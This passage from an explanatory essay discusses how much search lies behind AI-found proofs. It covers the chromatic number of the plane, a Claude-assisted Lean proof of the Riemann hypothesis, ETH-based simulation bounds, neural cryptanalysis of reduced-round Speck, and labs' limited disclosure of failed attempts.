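for the standard kind of Turing machine with several tapes. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) develops a simulation from OpenAI's theorem. It needs more than the result for 3-SAT, because the usual formula for a T-step computation has about T log T variables, and that would cancel the gain just as it does for Travelling Salesman.

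So for very long proofs, trying every candidate is not the best general method, even without guidance. This doesn't contradict Church and Turing's theorem, because the search here is limited to T steps from the start.

The result depends on the checking time T, though, not the proof's length. Brute force finds a proof of L bits in at most 2^L attempts. If checking the proof takes L log L steps, the new exponent is already larger than L, so the result can help only with proofs that a machine can check in little more time than it takes to read them. Many Lean proofs take longer than that to check, since a tactic of a few characters can start a long computation. The sizes needed for a gain are also larger than for 3-SAT. With natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent stays permanently below T only once T has more than ten million digits.

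### Search made hard on purpose

Cryptographers want the search for a key to be one that guidance can't shorten. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, and its designers try to ensure that a key with 127 correct bits produces output as meaningless as a random key would. This removes the feedback that makes other searches manageable. If an attacker could tell after each bit whether it was right, 256 tries would be more than enough.

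ETH was never sufficient for this, because it concerned the worst formulas of each size, while a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key. According to NDTV, the refutation doesn't directly break existing encryption. The new bound doesn't currently support GeekWeek's suggestion that the refutation could threaten encryption in future. If a formula describing a 128-bit cipher has 10,000 variables, the bound is about 2^7300 steps, assuming a hidden constant of 1 and natural logarithms, compared with 2^128 trials to test every key.

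Learned guidance has had some success against deliberately weakened ciphers. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained neural networks on Speck32/64, a small cipher that scrambles its input in 22 rounds, and used them to attack a version with only 11. The networks could tell slightly scrambled data from random data, which let them score guesses at part of the key by how promising they were. The attack took less computation than the best earlier one on that version. The score works like a value function, but it becomes less reliable as more rounds separate the network's data from the original input.

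## The chromatic number of the plane: an argument in place of a search

The chromatic number of the plane is the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Finding it is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. Seven colours are enough, because regular hexagons slightly less than one unit across can tile the plane in a repeating seven-colour pattern that keeps hexagons of the same colour more than one unit apart.

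To show that some number of colours is too few, one can look for a finite set of points that already needs more. Joining every two points that are one unit apart turns the set into a unit-distance graph. As *Coloring Monomial Cayley Graphs* (2026) notes, any colouring of the plane also colours the graph, so the plane needs at least as many colours as the graph does. A graph with seven points, the Moser spindle, shows that three colours are too few:

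1. Draw two equilateral triangles with sides of one unit that share a side. With only three colours, both outer tips must take the colour that the shared side doesn't use, so the tips match.
2. Add a copy of this rhombus that starts from the same tip, and rotate it around that tip until the two far tips are one unit apart.
3. Both far tips match the tip where the rhombuses meet, so they match each other, which breaks the rule.

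### The search for larger graphs

For almost 70 years nobody could improve on four. Then in 2018 Aubrey de Grey, a longevity researcher and amateur mathematician, published a graph with 1,581 points that needs five colours. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Amazing progress on longstanding open problems*, called it the first significant progress on the problem since 1950. An online collaboration, Polymath16, went on to look for smaller graphs, clearer explanations of why they need five colours, and graphs that need six. Marijn Heule got down to 510 points and Jaan Parts to 509. (People have also looked for different kinds of graph. *A Moser-spindle-free 5-chromatic unit distance graph on 2131 vertices in the plane* (2026) gives one that contains no spindle.)

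Once someone has proposed a graph, a program has to show that no four-colouring works. A graph with 509 points has 4^509 possible colourings, or about 10^306, but a satisfiability solver can rule them all out. Reservoir's *Hadwiger-Nelson Problem Formalization in Lean 4* describes a Lean proof that no four-colouring works for Heule's graph. Building the proof takes about an hour and more than 20 gigabytes of memory.

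Finding the right graph is harder, because a new point can go anywhere in the plane. Polymath16's participants narrowed the choice by treating points as complex numbers and generating them from a few numbers of absolute value one. Even so, nobody found a graph that needs six colours.

Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős proved in 1951 that if five colours are too few for the plane, they are also too few for some finite set of points. In that case, a program that tried every finite unit-distance graph would eventually find one that needs more than five colours, but the theorem sets no limit on that graph's size.

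### From graphs to areas

OpenAI's October 2026 release included a proof that five colours are too few, so the answer is six or seven. The theorist Bill Gasarch, who writes a blog with Fortnow, first assumed that OpenAI had run a clever search for a larger graph. Gasarch (2026) explains in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that the proof contains no such graph. The proof concerns measurable colourings, in which each colour covers a set of points with a well-defined area. Other colourings can scatter a colour so irregularly that it has no well-defined area.

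The proof has two parts. The first shows that if any five-colouring of the plane obeyed the rule, however irregular it was, there would also be a weak measurable five-colouring, meaning a measurable one that breaks the rule for almost no pairs of points. The second shows that no weak measurable five-colouring exists.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) summarises how the proof gets from an arbitrary colouring to a measurable one. The proof averages the colouring over many shifts and rotations and considers, for each colour, how often two points a given shift apart both have that colour. It then breaks this pattern into waves, some smooth and others too irregular to measure. The central theorem is that the irregular part must be pure noise, like separate coin flips at every point. Such noise can't help keep points one unit apart in different colours, so the proof can discard it. What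 remains gives each point a share of each colour, and two points one unit apart almost never have a share of the same colour. Assigning each point any colour it has a share of then produces the weak measurable colouring.

Area alone can't rule out five colours. Quanta Magazine (2023) reported a proof that a measurable set with no two points one unit apart covers less than 25% of the plane, so four such sets can't fill it. Ruling out five this way would require a limit below 20%, but one such set, known since 1967, covers nearly 23%. OpenAI's proof therefore uses the way the colours fit together around a point. Two points 60° apart on a circle of radius one are one unit apart, so they need different colours. Restrictions like this are used to show that at most two colours can occur in almost any direction, and a topological argument then leads to a contradiction.

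### Why this differs from pruning

Even with better guidance about where to add points, a program would still have had to find a particular graph and rule out every five-colouring of it. OpenAI's proof and de Bruijn and Erdős's theorem together imply that a finite graph needing six colours exists, but the proof doesn't produce one, and nobody knows how many points it would have. It could be too large for any computer to store. The new proof replaces the old search tree with one made up of possible steps in an argument about waves, areas and angles, and the size of the smallest six-colour graph doesn't affect this new tree.

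The theorem that turns arbitrary colourings into measurable ones also holds for any number of colours. So the question of whether the plane needs six or seven colours is now also a question about measurable colourings.

Gasarch concludes that "Searching has reached its limits; we need a new approach". This is a reasonable judgement about searching for graphs after eight years without finding one that needs six colours, though a failed search can't prove that no search will ever find one. But somebody or something still had to find the new approach, and as Newell and Simon warned, redescribing a problem may only move the search into the space of possible descriptions.

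A model that had learned from the literature may not have had to search far for this description, because other researchers were already close to the approach. Measurable colourings weren't a new idea, since Kenneth Falconer had proved in 1981 that they need at least five colours. It was surprising that the result carries over to all colourings, because László Székely had conjectured in 1984 that the minimum number of colours can differ between the two cases. However, in the same month as OpenAI's release, Davies (2026) proved in *Measurable obstructions for unmeasurable colourings* that the minimum is the same in every space of four or more dimensions. He used a different method and still gave five as the best lower bound for the plane, but he hoped to extend his result there. In five dimensions, he raised the lower bound from 10 to 24, partly by carrying over results about measurable colourings.

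### How well others have checked the proof

The Lean version has about 24,500 lines, and Xie reports that its statement covers all five-colourings, not just measurable ones. Xie did not compile it, and notes that its settings turn off an optional check by an independent program. OpenAI's manuscripts had not yet been peer reviewed.

Later papers differ in how cautiously they treat the result. *Euclidean Ramsey Theory for Lines and Finite Configurations* (2026) accepts it and credits OpenAI with "entirely new techniques". *Ordinary and measurable colorings of Euclidean three-space* (2026) states the step from arbitrary to measurable colourings as an assumption wherever it uses that step. Nobody seems to have published a shorter proof.

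### Seventeen million lines for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. The function's behaviour is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the hypothesis, developed with the company's model Claude. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, which makes it about 700 times as long as the Lean proof about the plane.

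The next day, the communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints in full. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, one in about three minutes and another in about 28. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, and Alpöge has said that some of the mathematics in Claude's work was beyond his expertise.

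The shortest Lean proof is at most 17 million lines long and may be far shorter. Some of the 17 million lines go beyond the original hypothesis to prove a generalised version for a family of related functions.

Some of the length may also come from formalizing known results that Mathlib lacks, as it did with OpenAI's unit-distance proof, which took about 67,000 lines of Lean per page. At that rate, 17.4 million lines would cover only about 260 pages. The rate must vary enormously from one proof to another, so a line count is a poor guide to the length of the underlying argument, and 260 pages is not an estimate for the Riemann proof.

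The way Alpöge and Claude worked probably also added to the length. They began in earnest on 6 October, 45 days before the release. If they wrote all the code in that time, it grew by an average of 386,000 lines a day, far too fast for a person to edit it for brevity.

Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are also examining Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis, which he wrote without AI. If the draft is correct, the hypothesis can be proved in 900 pages of ordinary mathematics, though a Lean version might also run to millions of lines.

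### AI proofs that people have shortened

OpenAI's October release also included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These would be real numbers very close to 1 at which certain relatives of the zeta function equal zero, and number theorists had spent decades trying to rule them out. Within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians were posting ever simpler versions of the proof. Ben Green of Oxford got a particularly elegant one by talking with OpenAI's model Astra, and claims no human originality for it. Others simplified Green's version with more help from AI. One of them, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, shortened it to three pages. Barreto says he was aiming for more elementary methods and that these happened to make the proof shorter.

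People improved OpenAI's unit-distance proof too. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model proved that the number can grow like n^(1+δ) for some δ > 0 but didn't give a value, and OpenAI reports that Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ = 0.014 works. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* quotes Bloom as saying that the original proof was valid but human researchers "significantly improved" it. Simpler refutations of the exponential time hypothesis also appeared within days of the originals.

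These cases suggest that the first proof an AI finds is often more complicated than it needs to be, and the Riemann proof probably is too. How much simpler it will become is much less certain, because successful simplifications attract more attention than failed ones. People in these cases also started from papers written in ordinary mathematical language, whereas with the Riemann proof they have to start from code. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of the proof's methods.

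Shortening a proof reduces the size of the certificate, but it doesn't measure how much search it took to find the first version. Barreto started with a working argument and the knowledge that the theorem was true, while the model that first proved it had neither.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

To judge how much search came before a proof, one would need to know how many problems the model tried, how many attempts it made at each, and how much computation those attempts used. OpenAI has disclosed some of these figures for some results.

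The clearest case is First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems that mathematicians chose. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it ran an internal model on all ten, and it shares the attempts. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, puts the number solved at five. Since OpenAI did not pick the problems and the total is known, the result includes the failures as well as the successes.

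OpenAI published the prompt that produced the unit-distance proof. ypyl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture* that with more computation, the model found the proof in up to 48% of repeated attempts. At that rate, it would need about two attempts on average. But the rate doesn't measure how much the model searched within each attempt, and OpenAI already knew the model could solve the problem when it repeated the attempts.

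Tsai (2026) quotes a description of the process, apparently from the unit-distance paper. The model received an AI-written statement of the problem, and people examined its answer closely only after an automatic grading system rated it probably correct. Such a system is most useful when a model is working on many problems at once, so there may have been many failures that nobody outside OpenAI saw.

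OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents "a selection of ten results". According to Willison (2026), OpenAI claims to have spent less than $2,000 on each. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, considers that a fantastic result for $2,000, but adds that the cost should also include any failed attempts and part of the model's development. Willison noted that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had spent the same amount on without success.

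That question matters even more for the October release, which contains 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems by Xie's count. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI spent $2,000 on every group it tried. Readers couldn't tell from the published proofs whether it tried 400 groups to solve these 372, at about $2,150 per success, or 40,000, at about $215,000 per success.

Some of the October manuscripts come with abridged records of the model's reasoning, which show that it abandoned some approaches. In the record for a conjecture by Erdős about sums of reciprocals, the model never resolved a concern that one line of argument was circular, and it found a key device of the final proof only later. Because the records are abridged, they can't show how many other approaches the model tried.

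Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof also mentions changes of direction. He and Claude started by adapting existing methods, turned to the distribution of primes on 20 October, and made the decisive advance on 15 November by combining several techniques. The account shows roughly how the work proceeded but not how much searching it involved, and Alpöge chose many of the directions himself.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems intended partly to supply a "denominator" for AI results in mathematics. On Epoch AI's Erdős problems, where the total was known, failed attempts far outnumbered successful ones. No such count seems to be available for the five-colour proof, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the model reached the idea of measurable colourings almost at once or after thousands of failed attempts. OpenAI could get a rough figure by rerunning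 the same model on the problem, without access to the published proof, and recording the total computation it used before succeeding.
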